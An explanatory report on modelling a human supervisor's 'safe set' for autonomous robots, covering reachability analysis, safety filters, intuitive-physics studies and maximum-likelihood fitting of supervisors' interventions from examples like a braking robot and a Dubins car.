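# Human safe sets: modelling when a supervisor intervenes in the autonomous actions of a robot team

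## What is a human safe set?

A human safe set is the set of situations in which a particular person supervising an autonomous robot judges it to be safe and leaves it alone. The concept comes from research on human-robot teams and mostly concerns one person supervising several robots that need little intervention. For example, someone watching six delivery robots cross a car park may see one heading straight for a bollard. The robot may have detected the bollard and be about to swerve, or its sensors may have missed it, but the supervisor can't tell which while it keeps going straight. Intervening immediately may waste effort on a robot that needed no help, while waiting to see whether it swerves may leave too little time to stop it.

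A supervisor watches one or more autonomous robots and may step in, but does not steer them continuously. An intervention is any act by which the supervisor corrects, stops or rescues a robot. Supervisors can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an intervention for a robot that had detected an obstacle and would have avoided it unaided. A miss is a failure to intervene for a robot that needed help. A miss is more serious because it can end in a crash, but false positives also matter because they take the supervisor's attention away from the other robots. This problem gets worse as the team grows.

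Whether an intervention is a false positive depends on what the robot has detected, not just on its distance from the obstacle. If two robots have the same position, speed and heading, but only one has detected the obstacle, the supervisor needs to step in only for the other. The supervisor cannot see what a robot has detected and has to infer it from how the robot moves.

McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the idea of using a set to describe the supervisor's side of this in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*. Their motivating example is a driver who manages a fleet of self-driving delivery robots and takes full control only for the last stretch of each trip. They propose that such a person has an internal boundary between safe and unsafe states, and intervenes when a robot crosses it,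 whether or not the robot is objectively in danger. If that is roughly right, engineers can estimate the boundary from where the supervisor has intervened before, and program the robots to turn away from detected obstacles before they reach it. A robot that crosses it anyway has probably not detected the obstacle, so the supervisor should attend to it. The Berkeley group proved a version of this for an idealised supervisor and ran one user study with simulated robots.

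One reason to use a set, rather than a running score of how nervous the supervisor feels, is that the data are usually binary. In *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety*, McPherson (2022) claims that every application of automation to date has kept a human backup (airliners still carry two pilots after decades of autopilots), and that the most common input these people have is a stop alert or a takeover switch. McPherson interprets the moment of takeover as a crossing from safe to unsafe, and a set is the simplest mathematical object that has such a crossing.

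The other reason is that control engineers already had a well-developed theory of safe sets for machines, called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. The human version takes nearly all of its methods from that theory.

### The point of no return

A robot's state consists of the numbers that describe it at one moment. For a robot that drives in a straight line towards a wall, these are its distance d from the wall and its speed v. A robot that moves around on a floor needs more numbers, such as two for position and one for heading.

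The dynamics are the rule for how the state changes, written in general form as dx/dt = f(x, u, δ). Here x is the state and u is the control, which is what the robot can choose within its limits, such as how hard to brake. The disturbance, δ, covers everything else that affects the motion, such as a gust of wind, a slippery patch or an error in the engineers' model. The theory assumes that the disturbance also has known limits.

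The keep-out set contains the states that must never occur. For the robot and the wall, these are the states with d at or below zero.

A robot can be outside the keep-out set and still be unsafe. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives the example of an object that is right at the limit and still moving towards it, so inertia carries it over however hard it brakes. A robot that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, a formula that *Analytical Construction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Simultaneous State and Input Constraints* (2024) gives for a particle approaching a barrier. A robot travelling at 4 metres per second that can brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared therefore needs 16/8 = 2 metres. If it is half a metre from the wall it is heading towards, it has not touched anything yet, but a collision is unavoidable.

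States like this one make up the backward-reachable set. Tomlin (2015), in *Hybrid Systems in Human-Centered Automation*, describes it as all the states from which, for every possible control action, some action of the disturbance can drive the system into the unsafe region within a given time. It contains the keep-out set itself plus the states that lead there inevitably. Everything else is the true safe set. (Terminology wobbles here. Strictly, as *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) has it, a backward-reachable *set* holds the states that enter the unsafe region at one exact time. The states that enter it at any moment up to then form a *tube*. McPherson and colleagues write "set" for what is really the tube, and most readers will not mind.)

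The true safe set is viable, meaning that from each state in it the robot can move in some way that keeps it inside the set for all time. The set of states where the robot is not touching the wall isn't viable, because the robot at half a metre and 4 metres per second cannot avoid hitting the wall. The set of states at least a stopping distance from the wall is viable, because full braking always keeps the robot inside it. The true safe set is the largest viable set that contains no keep-out states. It contains every other such set, which is why *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) describes the function behind it as the least conservative certificate of safety available.

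The safe set depends on the limits assumed for the disturbance. If slippery ground can reduce the robot's braking by up to 1 metre per second squared, the worst-case stopping distance from 4 metres per second rises from 2 metres to about 2.7, and the safe set shrinks. Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, explain that wide limits leave the robot little room to operate, but the guarantee no longer holds if the real disturbance exceeds the limits. The "true" safe set is therefore true relative to a model. It is still much more definite than anyone's impression of what looks dangerous, and the rest of this report uses it as the fixed reference for judging the supervisor's set.

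### The value function

A state is either in the set or not, but it also helps to know how far inside the set it lies, which the value function measures.

The calculation starts with a payoff, l(x), which is negative for keep-out states and positive for all others. It is usually the signed distance to the obstacle. From a starting state x, the control keeps the payoff as high as possible while the disturbance pushes it as low as possible. The value V(x) is the lowest payoff along the resulting path. With signed distance as the payoff, V(x) is how close the robot comes to the obstacle under the best avoiding action and the worst disturbance. A negative value means that a collision is unavoidable in the worst case. States with V(x) ≥ 0 form the true safe set, and larger values indicate safer states.

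Against a wall the best avoiding action is to brake fully, so for a robot moving towards it, with no disturbance, the value is

V = d − v²/(2a)

At 5 metres from the wall and 4 metres per second, with the brakes described above, V is 5 − 2 = 3, so a robot that starts braking now will stop 3 metres short of the wall. At the same speed, V is zero 2 metres from the wall, which is the true boundary of the safe set. The boundary's distance from the wall grows with the square of the speed, from 0.5 metres at 2 metres per second to 4.5 metres at 6 metres per second. Scobee (2020), in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows the same pattern for a system between two walls, which has to slow down as it nears either of them.

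The time horizon, or how far ahead we look, also matters. A robot 1.8 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 4 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in the first half second of full braking. Over that half second it seems safe, with 0.3 metres to spare. But it needs a full second to stop, and it would hit the wall before then. The value therefore depends on the time horizon until the horizon is long enough to cover the whole manoeuvre. Safe sets use the settled value, which no longer depends on time.

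For the wall one can guess the answer. For most systems one cannot, and the value function has to come out of an equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality. It looks forbidding but expresses a fairly simple observation. At any state, one of two things must be true. Either the robot is already as close to the obstacle as it is ever going to get, in which case the value equals the present payoff. Or the closest approach still lies ahead. In that case, as long as both sides play as well as possible, the value does not change as the robot moves, because the eventual closest approach was settled from the start. In symbols, with T the end of the time horizon:

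min { l(x) − V(x, t),  ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over δ, of (∂V/∂x · f(x, u, δ)) } = 0,  with V(x, T) = l(x)

The first entry in the braces is the present payoff minus the lowest payoff from now on. It cannot be negative, since "from now on" includes the present. The second entry is the rate at which the value changes as the state moves, with the control chosen to raise the value as much as possible and the disturbance chosen to lower it. The equation requires that neither entry be negative and that at least one be zero. The condition at the end sets the starting point for the calculation, which runs backwards in time from T.

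We can check this equation on the robot and the wall. As the robot rolls forward, d shrinks at a rate v, which lowers the value at the same rate. Braking at a rate b reduces the speed, which raises the value at a rate v·b/a. The value therefore changes at a rate of −v + v·b/a. The best the robot can do is brake at b = a, which makes this rate, the second entry in the equation, exactly zero. The first entry is v²/(2a), which is positive, so the equation holds. If the robot instead coasts at 4 metres per second, it loses 4 metres of value every second. Starting 5 metres from the wall, where V is 3 metres, it has three quarters of a second before V reaches zero.

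Without the first entry, a trajectory that passed through an obstacle and came out on the far side could end with a good payoff and count as safe. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) can treat a trajectory as unsafe if it violates the constraint even for a moment, because the value records the lowest payoff at any time.

The "max over u, min over δ" makes this a game between two players, the control and the disturbance. Engineers model a disturbance such as wind as an opponent because a control that keeps the robot safe in the worst case also keeps it safe in every other case. In Scobee's formulation, the disturbance can depend on the control's current value but not on its future values. This gives the disturbance a slight advantage, which makes the analysis cautious.

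In practice a computer solves the inequality on a grid of states. The method's main limit is that this grid grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state. With a hundred grid points per variable, a two-variable state needs ten thousand points and a six-variable state needs a trillion. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) builds on DeepReach, a method that avoids such a grid by approximating the value function with a neural network. The simple robots in the Berkeley work did not need DeepReach.

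### The minimally invasive controller

Solving for the value function also yields the best avoiding action at every state, which is the control that attains the maximum in the inequality. If a delivery robot always applied this control, it would brake fully whenever it faced a wall, however distant, and would deliver few parcels.

The minimally invasive controller applies the best avoiding action only where there is no alternative. In Scobee's notation, let g₀(x) be whatever the robot would otherwise do at state x in order to get on with its job, and g*(x) the best avoiding action. The controller then uses

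g₀(x) if V(x) > 0, and g*(x) otherwise

Inside the safe set, the robot can follow any plan. At the boundary, where V has fallen to zero, the avoiding action takes over. This action never lets V fall further, so the robot cannot leave the set. Akametalu and colleagues call this rule the least restrictive control law. It is a type of safety filter. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) describes safety filters as methods that monitor a system's planned actions and modify them where necessary.

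The guarantee also holds if the robot switches at a value of V above zero. Akametalu and colleagues prove that the controls can keep the robot within any set of states where V is at least some non-negative threshold. A robot that starts braking at V = 1, which at 4 metres per second means 3 metres from the wall, will halt a metre short and is just as safe, though it has less room to work in. Designers can therefore choose how early a robot begins to avoid obstacles without losing the safety guarantee, and the proposal to adapt robots to their supervisors depends on this freedom.

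The rule has two drawbacks. Whatever produces g₀ has no information about the boundary and may keep steering the robot towards it, so control can switch back and forth between the plan and the avoiding action. Akametalu and colleagues report that such a system can chatter or stall. More seriously for the car park, the controller only guards against obstacles in the keep-out set, which an obstacle enters when the robot detects it. If the robot misses the bollard, V stays high, the avoiding action never comes on, and the robot drives into the bollard even though its safety controller is working as designed. The human supervisor is there to intervene when the robot misses an obstacle.

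In the formula, g₀ can be a person at the controls instead of a computer program. Tomlin's slides include a collision-avoidance test with small rotorcraft in which the pilots were told to try to make the vehicles collide. There, the humans supplied the plan and the software took over when needed to prevent a collision. McPherson and colleagues noticed that a supervisor of autonomous robots has the same role as that software. The robots supply the plans, and the person lets them act freely until one reaches a boundary, then takes over. So they model the supervisor as a minimally invasive controller that intervenes at the boundary of the human safe set. This boundary may differ from the true one, since people may be wrong about how the robots move.

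### A car that cannot stop

The Berkeley experiments did not use a robot that brakes. They used the Dubins car, a standard simplified vehicle that travels at constant speed and can only choose how sharply to turn, up to some limit. Its state has three numbers: two for position and one, θ, for heading. In the 2018 study the speed was 3 and the turning rate u could take any value between −1 and 1:

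dx/dt = 3 cos θ,  dy/dt = 3 sin θ,  dθ/dt = u

Speed divided by turning rate gives the radius of the tightest circle the car can drive, which here is 3. The car cannot slow down, so it can avoid an obstacle only by turning early enough.

Take a round obstacle of radius 1 and a car that heads for its centre from a distance D. (The study's obstacles may have had another size; 1 keeps the arithmetic simple.) The best avoiding action is to turn fully to one side. The car then moves along a circle of radius 3, whose centre lies 3 units to the side of where the turn began. By Pythagoras, the centre of that circle is √(D² + 9) away from the centre of the obstacle. Subtract 3 for the radius of the turn and 1 for the radius of the obstacle, and what remains is the gap by which the car clears it:

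V = √(D² + 9) − 4

From 4 units away the value is 5 − 4 = 1, so the car clears the obstacle by one unit. The value reaches zero when D is √7, or about 2.65. A car closer than this and heading for the centre will hit the obstacle whichever way it turns, even though it may be up to 1.65 units from the obstacle's edge.

That stretch of open floor is why the unsafe region extends in front of the obstacle. For cars all heading in the same direction, the region seen from above looks like the obstacle with a pointed nose on the side the cars approach from. The tip lies on the centre line, where turning left is no better than turning right. The nose gets shorter away from the centre line, because a car that is going to hit the obstacle off-centre needs less of a turn to miss it. There is no nose behind the obstacle, since a car there is already driving away. The larger a car's turning circle, the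 longer the nose in front of every obstacle.

When the car's heading changes, the nose of the unsafe region rotates to face the new direction of approach. The complete unsafe region, with heading as the third dimension, is therefore a column that twists as it rises, and the pictures in the Berkeley papers are mostly slices through it at a single heading. Position alone doesn't determine whether the car is safe. A car two units from the centre of the obstacle cannot avoid a collision if it faces the obstacle, but is safe if it faces away. The supervisor therefore has to judge position and heading together, for a car that does not slow down.

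When a robot runs under a minimally invasive controller that switches at V = 0, a supervisor cannot tell whether it has detected an obstacle until it reaches the boundary of its safe set. This applies to both the robot that brakes and the one that turns. In the wall example, a robot 2.5 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second is still at full speed whether or not it has detected the wall. It reaches the 2-metre boundary an eighth of a second later. A robot that has detected the wall brakes there, so an observer can identify one that hasn't only when it fails to brake, and by then it is too close to stop in time. A supervisor whose only tool is a stop button therefore has to act while the robot is still inside the true safe set, even if they know the true stopping distance to the centimetre, and will stop some robots that were about to brake anyway.

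## Why do supervisors step in when a robot is in no danger?

Even a perfectly informed supervisor with a stop button has to act slightly early, but real people act much earlier. McPherson and colleagues let each participant drive a simulated Dubins car for one minute, then showed them scenes in which the car headed for an obstacle and asked them to choose where to step in to prevent the crash. In 397 of the 440 recorded interventions (90%), the car could still have steered clear, and in 115 it could have steered clear of an obstacle twice the size.

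McPherson compares this exercise to a game of chicken. The participants only had to decide how long to let a car head for a crash before stepping in, so doubts about whether it had detected the obstacle can't explain much of why they stepped in early. They may have misjudged how sharply the car could turn, wanted some room to spare, or both. The Berkeley group's model of the supervisor allows for both possibilities.

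### The noisy idealised supervisor

The robot moves according to its true dynamics, f. The supervisor predicts the robot's movements with an internal model, f_S, which may be wrong. Running the reachability calculation on f_S instead of f gives a second value function, V_S, which is how close the supervisor expects the robot to come to the obstacle if it does its best to avoid it.

The supervisor may also want some clearance left over. The model includes this as a margin, μ, so the supervisor steps in when V_S falls to μ, and their safe set is

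Ω_S = { x : V_S(x) ≥ μ }

The robot in the wall example needs 2 metres to stop from 4 metres per second. If the supervisor thinks it can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, half the true rate, then V_S = d − v²/4, and the supervisor expects the robot to need 4 metres to stop. A supervisor who wants half a metre to spare therefore steps in when the robot is 4.5 metres from the wall.

A robot that has detected the wall starts to brake at 2 metres and stops in time. Stopping such a robot anywhere between 4.5 and 2 metres from the wall is a false positive. The robot crosses this zone in 0.625 seconds and always enters it before braking, so this supervisor will stop every robot that drives at the wall at this speed, whether or not it has detected the wall. The zone grows with speed. At 2 metres per second the supervisor acts at 1.5 metres when 0.5 would be enough, and at 6 metres per second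 they act at 9.5 metres when 4.5 would be enough.

The model has one more assumption, which is that the supervisor is conservative. In symbols, for every state x,

V(x) ≤ 0 implies V_S(x) ≤ μ

Whenever a robot is at or past the point of no return, the supervisor already thinks it is time to step in. The supervisor's safe set therefore lies entirely inside the true one, and the idealised supervisor never lets a robot leave the true safe set.

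A supervisor who underestimates the brakes meets this condition automatically, but one who overestimates them may not. Suppose a supervisor thinks the robot can brake at 6 metres per second squared and wants half a metre to spare. At 2 metres per second they step in at 0.83 metres, which is early enough, but at 4 metres per second they step in at 1.83 metres, which is too late. The half-metre margin makes up for the overestimate only up to about 3.5 metres per second, so the assumption excludes this supervisor from the model even though they are cautious about slow robots. The Berkeley group also excluded from the experiment any participant whose estimated safe set was not conservative, so its results probably overstate how cautious supervisors are in general.

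People also don't act at exactly the same point every time. In the noisy version of the model, the supervisor steps in when V_S reaches μ + w, where w is a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the judgement noise. McPherson and colleagues attribute the noise to observation errors or variation in reaction time.

If σ is 1 metre, a supervisor who normally acts at 4.5 metres will act between 3.5 and 5.5 metres about two thirds of the time, and will act too late in fewer than one approach in a hundred. If σ is 2 metres, they will act too late in about one approach in ten. Noise can therefore cause even a conservative supervisor to miss a robot in trouble. In the experiment, 43 of the 440 interventions came when the car could no longer have avoided the obstacle.

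Researchers usually model human decisions with a Boltzmann distribution rather than a normal one. It gives each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so people mostly choose good options and occasionally choose bad ones. Scobee explains that this fails here because, if the options are the places where the supervisor could step in and V_S is their value, the best option is always the one furthest from danger. For the supervisor above, V_S is 6 at 10 metres from the wall and 1 at 5 metres, so the Boltzmann model would make an intervention at 10 metres e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as one at 5 metres. Such a supervisor would tend to stop robots as soon as they set off. The normal distribution instead makes intervention most likely at the margin and less likely on either side of it.

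Scobee's argument rules out the Boltzmann model only if V_S alone measures how good an intervention is. If the measure also penalised needless interventions, the earliest place to step in would no longer be the best one. The normal distribution is convenient, but it also assigns the same probability to a one-metre error towards the wall and a one-metre error away from it. A supervisor who knows that stepping in late means a crash might well err more often on the early side.

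How often the supervisor judges the robot's safety also matters. The model has a fresh error for each judgement but does not specify how many judgements a supervisor makes as a robot approaches. If the robot's value is still one standard deviation above the margin, a single judgement leads to an intervention 16% of the time, while ten independent judgements would lead to at least one intervention about 82% of the time. So a supervisor who checks often will step in earlier than one who checks rarely, even if both have the same beliefs, margin and noise.

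### Do people simulate the robot in their heads?

The model requires the supervisor to have something like f_S, a set of dynamics they can use to predict how the robot will move. McPherson and colleagues take this idea from the theory in cognitive science that people predict physical events by running a rough mental simulation of them.

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the software that moves objects in a video game. It starts from an uncertain impression of where things are and simulates what happens next in small steps. It repeats this several times from slightly different starting points, and the share of runs that end in a given outcome gives the probability of that outcome.

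To test this, researchers showed 13 people 60 computer-generated towers of ten blocks each and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each tower would fall. Each person judged every tower six times. The researchers then ran a physics simulator on the same towers, with small random errors in the positions of the blocks and small random forces like a light tap. People's average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the results of this noisy simulation. Without these errors and forces, the simulator was right about every tower, but the correlation fell to 0.64. The participants were right only 66% of the time.

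One tower looked precarious but was balanced. People rated it one of the least stable in the set. The noisy simulation also ranked it among the least stable, because most towers that differ from it by a few millimetres fall.

Something similar could happen to a supervisor watching a robot that will just miss a bollard. If they are slightly unsure of its position and heading, many of the paths they imagine will end in a collision, even though the real path does not. They would then judge the robot unsafe even if they understood exactly how it moves. In the Berkeley model, noise scatters interventions evenly around the margin without changing the average. On Battaglia and colleagues' account, uncertainty can shift the average judgement towards danger, at least for a robot that would narrowly avoid a collision. Part of what engineers measure as a margin may therefore come from uncertainty, and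 μ and σ may be less separate than they are in the model.

Smith and Vul (2013), in *Sources of uncertainty in intuitive physics*, used a task that is closer to supervision than a stationary tower of blocks, because supervisors watch things that move. Fifty-two students played a version of the video game Pong in which a ball crossed the screen and disappeared behind a grey rectangle. They had to place a paddle where they thought the ball would come out. Each student completed 648 trials, in which the hidden part of the path varied in length from 600 to 1,000 pixels and included up to two bounces.

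The players caught 43.8% of the balls, compared with 11% expected by chance. They caught 69% on the shortest paths without a bounce and 32% on the longest paths with two bounces. Even when the ball travelled in a straight line, the spread of their guesses grew from 65 pixels on the shortest path to 94 on the longest.

Smith and Vul tested whether this spread came from people misperceiving the ball's starting position and direction, or from errors they introduced while imagining its movement. A model with only perceptual errors fitted the data much worse than a model with both kinds, while a model with only errors in the imagined movement fitted nearly as well as the full one. So most of the uncertainty seems to build up while people imagine the movement, and it increases the further ahead they have to predict.

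This fits poorly with a model that has one σ per supervisor. The further a robot has to travel before a possible collision, the less precise the supervisor's forecast should be. Interventions for fast robots, which need more room, should then scatter more widely than those for slow ones. The Berkeley cars all moved at the same speed, which would have hidden much of this effect.

The players also placed the paddle too close to the middle of the screen, and this bias grew on harder trials. Smith and Vul conclude that people combine their simulation with a general expectation about where things end up, and rely on the expectation more when the simulation is uncertain. A supervisor might do the same with expectations about robots. Someone who has just watched three robots crash may see danger in a fourth that is moving normally. The Berkeley model doesn't account for this, because f_S describes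 how the robot can move and doesn't include how often it fails.

People also seem to sense how uncertain they are. When researchers asked for a range instead of a single position in a similar game, participants gave wider ranges for the paths on which their guesses varied more. Supervisors may therefore leave extra room when they know their forecast is poor.

### Objections to mental simulation

Researchers disagree about how far the simulation theory extends. Marcus and Davis objected in 2013 that people's physical intuitions are good in some domains and poor in others. For example, we judge stacks of objects fairly well but have mistaken ideas about how projectiles fly. If so, supervisors may not have a usable simulation of an unfamiliar robot.

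*Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* offers another explanation, that people's accuracy depends on the task. The same participants were accurate when they interacted with a ball released from a pendulum, but often wrong when they drew its path. If someone cuts the string at the top of the swing, where the ball is momentarily still, the ball drops straight down. Only 24% of the people who saw a still picture drew this correctly, and 6% of those who watched the pendulum move.

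Pressing a button at the right moment is closer to the first task than to the second. This supports the Berkeley approach of learning from what supervisors do, rather than asking them to draw the region in which they think a robot is unsafe.

People also predict motion without simulating it. Smith, Dechter and colleagues (2013) had participants predict continuously which of two targets a bouncing ball would reach. Their predictions often matched a simulation run forward from the ball's current position, but they switched to simpler qualitative reasoning when that was more informative. A supervisor probably does this constantly. If a robot is driving away from the only obstacle in the room, for example, the supervisor can tell without simulating its path that it won't collide.

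*Life and Understanding* raises a more basic doubt about whether a computer simulation that reproduces human judgements tells us anything about how the brain makes them. McPherson and colleagues can largely avoid this question because they need only a model that predicts interventions, and they say they do not aim to establish people's exact cognitive processes. *When it all falls down* suggests that physical predictions are likely to be probabilistic whether people make them by simulation, rules or both. If so, the noise in the Berkeley model would still be justified even if the simulation theory were wrong.

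The tower and Pong experiments also don't show that people work out the best escape route for a vehicle, as the model assumes. Blocks and balls do not choose what to do, so people only have to imagine what will happen to them. The value function V_S requires the supervisor to imagine the best thing the robot *could* do and judge whether that would be good enough. It is much easier to imagine that the robot will carry on as it is, and to step in when that looks likely to end badly. A supervisor who does this will also act before the point of no return, and a fitted V_S might describe their interventions reasonably well even though they are not working out the robot's best option.

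### Drivers who take over unprompted

Cars with automated driving functions provide evidence from outside the laboratory, because each driver supervises one robot and can take control at any time. In everyday driving, drivers take over voluntarily much more often than in response to a prompt from the car.

Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, call unprompted takeovers discretionary and those made in response to an alarm mandatory. They analysed 304 takeover attempts for driving stability and mental workload, reasoning that the two kinds make different demands on the driver. A driver responding to an alarm has to work out quickly what is wrong, whereas one who takes over unprompted has already decided that something is. We can learn about a human safe set only from that decision.

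In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) gave 17 commuters a car that controlled its own speed and had them record their reason each time they took over. In one of the three groups of reasons, the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, but the drivers wanted it to behave differently. The researchers suggest that the car could adapt to these preferences, which would reduce takeovers and leave drivers more satisfied. They also found considerable differences between drivers.

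A supervisor may take over for reasons unrelated to safety. If a driver presses the accelerator because the car is going too slowly, the car's computer still records an intervention. If engineers treated every intervention as a sign that the car had crossed the boundary of the driver's safe set, they would wrongly infer that the driver considers slow driving dangerous. The Berkeley experiment avoided this problem because participants' only reason to intervene was to prevent a crash. Engineers would have to separate takeovers caused by worry from those caused by impatience before they could learn safe sets from ordinary driving.

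The task-capability interface, a theory from traffic psychology, may explain how much margin supervisors leave when they take over out of worry. According to the theory, drivers adjust their behaviour to keep a reserve between what the situation demands and what they feel able to handle. If this also applies to supervision, the same person should step in earlier in heavy traffic or when tired, even though the car's dynamics have not changed. A single fixed μ for each supervisor would then be an average over these conditions.

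The Berkeley experiment is better evidence of how far the car was from the point of no return than a driver's stated reason or a measure of workload, neither of which shows that distance. However, the experiment used a simulated car and participants with a minute's practice.

### Wrong beliefs, deliberate margins and not knowing

Suppose we watch a supervisor stop a robot 4.5 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second. The robot needed 2 metres. They may think its brakes are weaker than they are, or they may know exactly how well it brakes and want 2.5 metres to spare. They may also be allowing 0.625 seconds for their own reaction, during which the robot covers 2.5 metres. That is a margin too, but one of time, not distance. A single intervention can't tell us which it is. Interventions at several speeds can, because the distances grow differently:

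| Speed (m/s) | Distance the robot needs (m) | Supervisor thinks it brakes at 1.78 m/s² | Supervisor wants 2.5 m to spare | Supervisor allows 0.625 s to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 8.25 |

The Berkeley model can represent the first two of these exactly, with f_S and μ. It can only approximate the third, because μ is the same at every speed. This makes little difference for the Dubins car, which moves at a constant speed.

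For the Dubins car, a wrong belief and a margin change the shape of the boundary differently. A mistaken belief about turning lengthens the nose in front of the obstacle, while a margin makes the whole obstacle larger. With the same round obstacle of radius 1, a supervisor who thinks the car can turn only half as sharply as it really can will step in 3.6 units from the centre when the car approaches head-on. So will a supervisor who knows how the car turns but wants about 0.7 units of clearance. If the car instead drives past in a straight line, half a unit from the obstacle's edge, only the second supervisor steps in, because half a unit is less than the clearance they want. The first sees no danger, because the car doesn't have to turn to avoid the obstacle.

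The remaining cause of early intervention is that the supervisor doesn't know whether the robot has detected the obstacle. Suppose a supervisor has no false beliefs, wants no margin and reacts instantly, and their robots detect 80% of obstacles, the rate the Berkeley group used when it simulated robot teams. If a crash counts as a loss of 100 and a needless stop as a loss of 5, doing nothing when a robot drives at the wall has an expected loss of 20. The supervisor should therefore always press the stop button just before the 2-metre mark. Four out of five of those interventions will be false positives, although the supervisor has made no mistake.

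How much not knowing what a robot has detected leads supervisors to step in early depends on what they can do. In the Berkeley team task, participants had no stop button but could remove the obstacle with a mouse click. They could in principle wait until a car had passed the point where it should have turned, and click only if it hadn't. Not knowing what the car had detected was therefore less of a reason to act early, and beliefs, margins and reaction times should account for more of the false positives.

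The model has no variable for what the supervisor thinks the robot has detected, which is reasonable as long as the supervisor can judge only by the robot's movement. If the robot had a light that came on when it detected an obstacle, and the supervisor trusted the light, they would leave many robots alone at states where they now step in, even though their beliefs about the brakes and their preferred margin would be unchanged.

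The three causes also call for different responses. A supervisor who misjudges the brakes might improve with practice, although the evidence for this is mixed. Battaglia and colleagues found no improvement over repeated judgements of the towers, and Smith and Vul's players improved only from 42.7% to 44.9% between the first and second halves of the experiment. But those participants had a lifetime's experience of falling and bouncing objects, so they had less to learn than a supervisor watching an unfamiliar robot brake. A deliberate margin may not need correcting, since it can reflect how much risk the supervisor is willing to accept. Practice at judging distances does not help a supervisor who cannot tell whether the robot has detected the wall.

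## How is a supervisor's safe set estimated from interventions?

The Berkeley model has three unknowns for each supervisor: how they think the robot moves, how much margin they want and how much their judgement varies. McPherson and colleagues estimate all three from the states in which the supervisor intervened. They look for the beliefs under which those interventions are most consistent with one another.

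The list contains only the robot's state at the moment of each intervention. McPherson explains that most earlier methods for learning from people used whole trajectories, which would also have recorded how the person steered the robot out of trouble. Trajectories hold more information but take longer to collect and process, and he wanted to fit a model to each individual from a small dataset.

Even a small dataset takes some effort to collect because, as Scobee points out, engineers learn about someone's safe set this way only when that person already thinks something is going wrong. Waiting for that in a working fleet would be slow and sometimes dangerous, which is a good reason to stage the approaches in simulation.

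### Fitting the model

Engineers begin with a family of dynamics models that differ in one or more parameters, θ. For the braking robot, θ could be the deceleration that the supervisor thinks the brakes can produce. For the Dubins car, θ was the maximum turning rate. The true rate was 1, and the Berkeley group tried rates between 0 and 3. They solved the reachability calculation once for each rate and stored the resulting value functions in a library.

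The estimation uses a library of value functions because no formula was available for how the fit changes with θ. Each value function is the solution to a game between control and disturbance, so the usual optimisation methods, which use the slope of the fit to find its maximum, cannot be applied. Trying every candidate in turn avoids this problem. Later fits also take little computation, because a new supervisor of the same kind of robot requires no new reachability calculations.

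Suppose the person has intervened in p states, x₁ to x_p. The algorithm looks up the value of each state under a candidate V_i. If V_i is the supervisor's own value function, these values should follow a normal distribution around the margin μ, with standard deviation σ. The probability density of one of them is then

f = 1/√(2πσ²) · exp( −(V_i(x_j) − μ)² / (2σ²) )

If the interventions are independent, the density of the whole list is the product of p such terms. The values of μ and σ² that make this product largest are called the maximum-likelihood estimates. They turn out to be the mean and variance of the looked-up values:

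μ̂_i = (1/p) Σ V_i(x_j)  and  σ̂_i² = (1/p) Σ (V_i(x_j) − μ̂_i)²

The algorithm repeats this for every candidate and chooses the one with the greatest likelihood. We can simplify that last step. The squared deviations add up to p·σ̂_i², so when we put the estimates back into the product, the exponent is −p/2 for every candidate:

L*_i = (2πσ̂_i²)^(−p/2) · e^(−p/2)

Only σ̂_i differs between candidates, and a smaller σ̂_i gives a greater likelihood, so the best candidate is the one under which the interventions have the smallest variance. The ratio of its likelihood to another candidate's is the inverse ratio of their standard deviations, raised to the power p. A slight difference in standard deviation therefore becomes decisive after enough interventions.

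### A worked example

A supervisor watches the braking robot drive at the wall and steps in four times. When the robot is travelling at 2 metres per second, they act at 1.4 and 1.6 metres from the wall, and at 4 metres per second they act at 4.3 and 4.7 metres. The library has three candidates, for a believed braking b of 1, 2 and 4 metres per second squared. The true figure is 4. Each candidate gives the value d − v²/(2b):

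| Believed braking (m/s²) | Values at 2 m/s | Values at 4 m/s | Estimated margin μ̂ (m) | Estimated noise σ̂ (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6, −0.4 | −3.7, −3.3 | −2.0 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.9, 1.1 | 2.3, 2.7 | 1.75 | 0.77 |

If the supervisor believes the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, they would have expected it to stop between 0.3 and 0.7 metres short of the wall at each of the four interventions. This belief explains the interventions most consistently, so the method selects it, with a margin of 0.5 metres. It is about 550 times as likely as the correct belief and about 8,300 times as likely as a belief of 1 metre per second squared.

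For this robot, we can get the same answer by drawing a straight line. The supervisor acts when d − v²/(2b) equals μ, which means at a distance of

d = μ + (1/b) · (v²/2)

If we plot d against v²/2, the slope is 1/b and the intercept is μ, and choosing the smallest variance is the same as fitting the line by least squares. The average distances are 1.5 metres where v²/2 is 2 and 4.5 metres where it is 8. The slope is therefore 3/6, or 0.5, so the believed braking b is 2 and the intercept μ is 0.5 metres.

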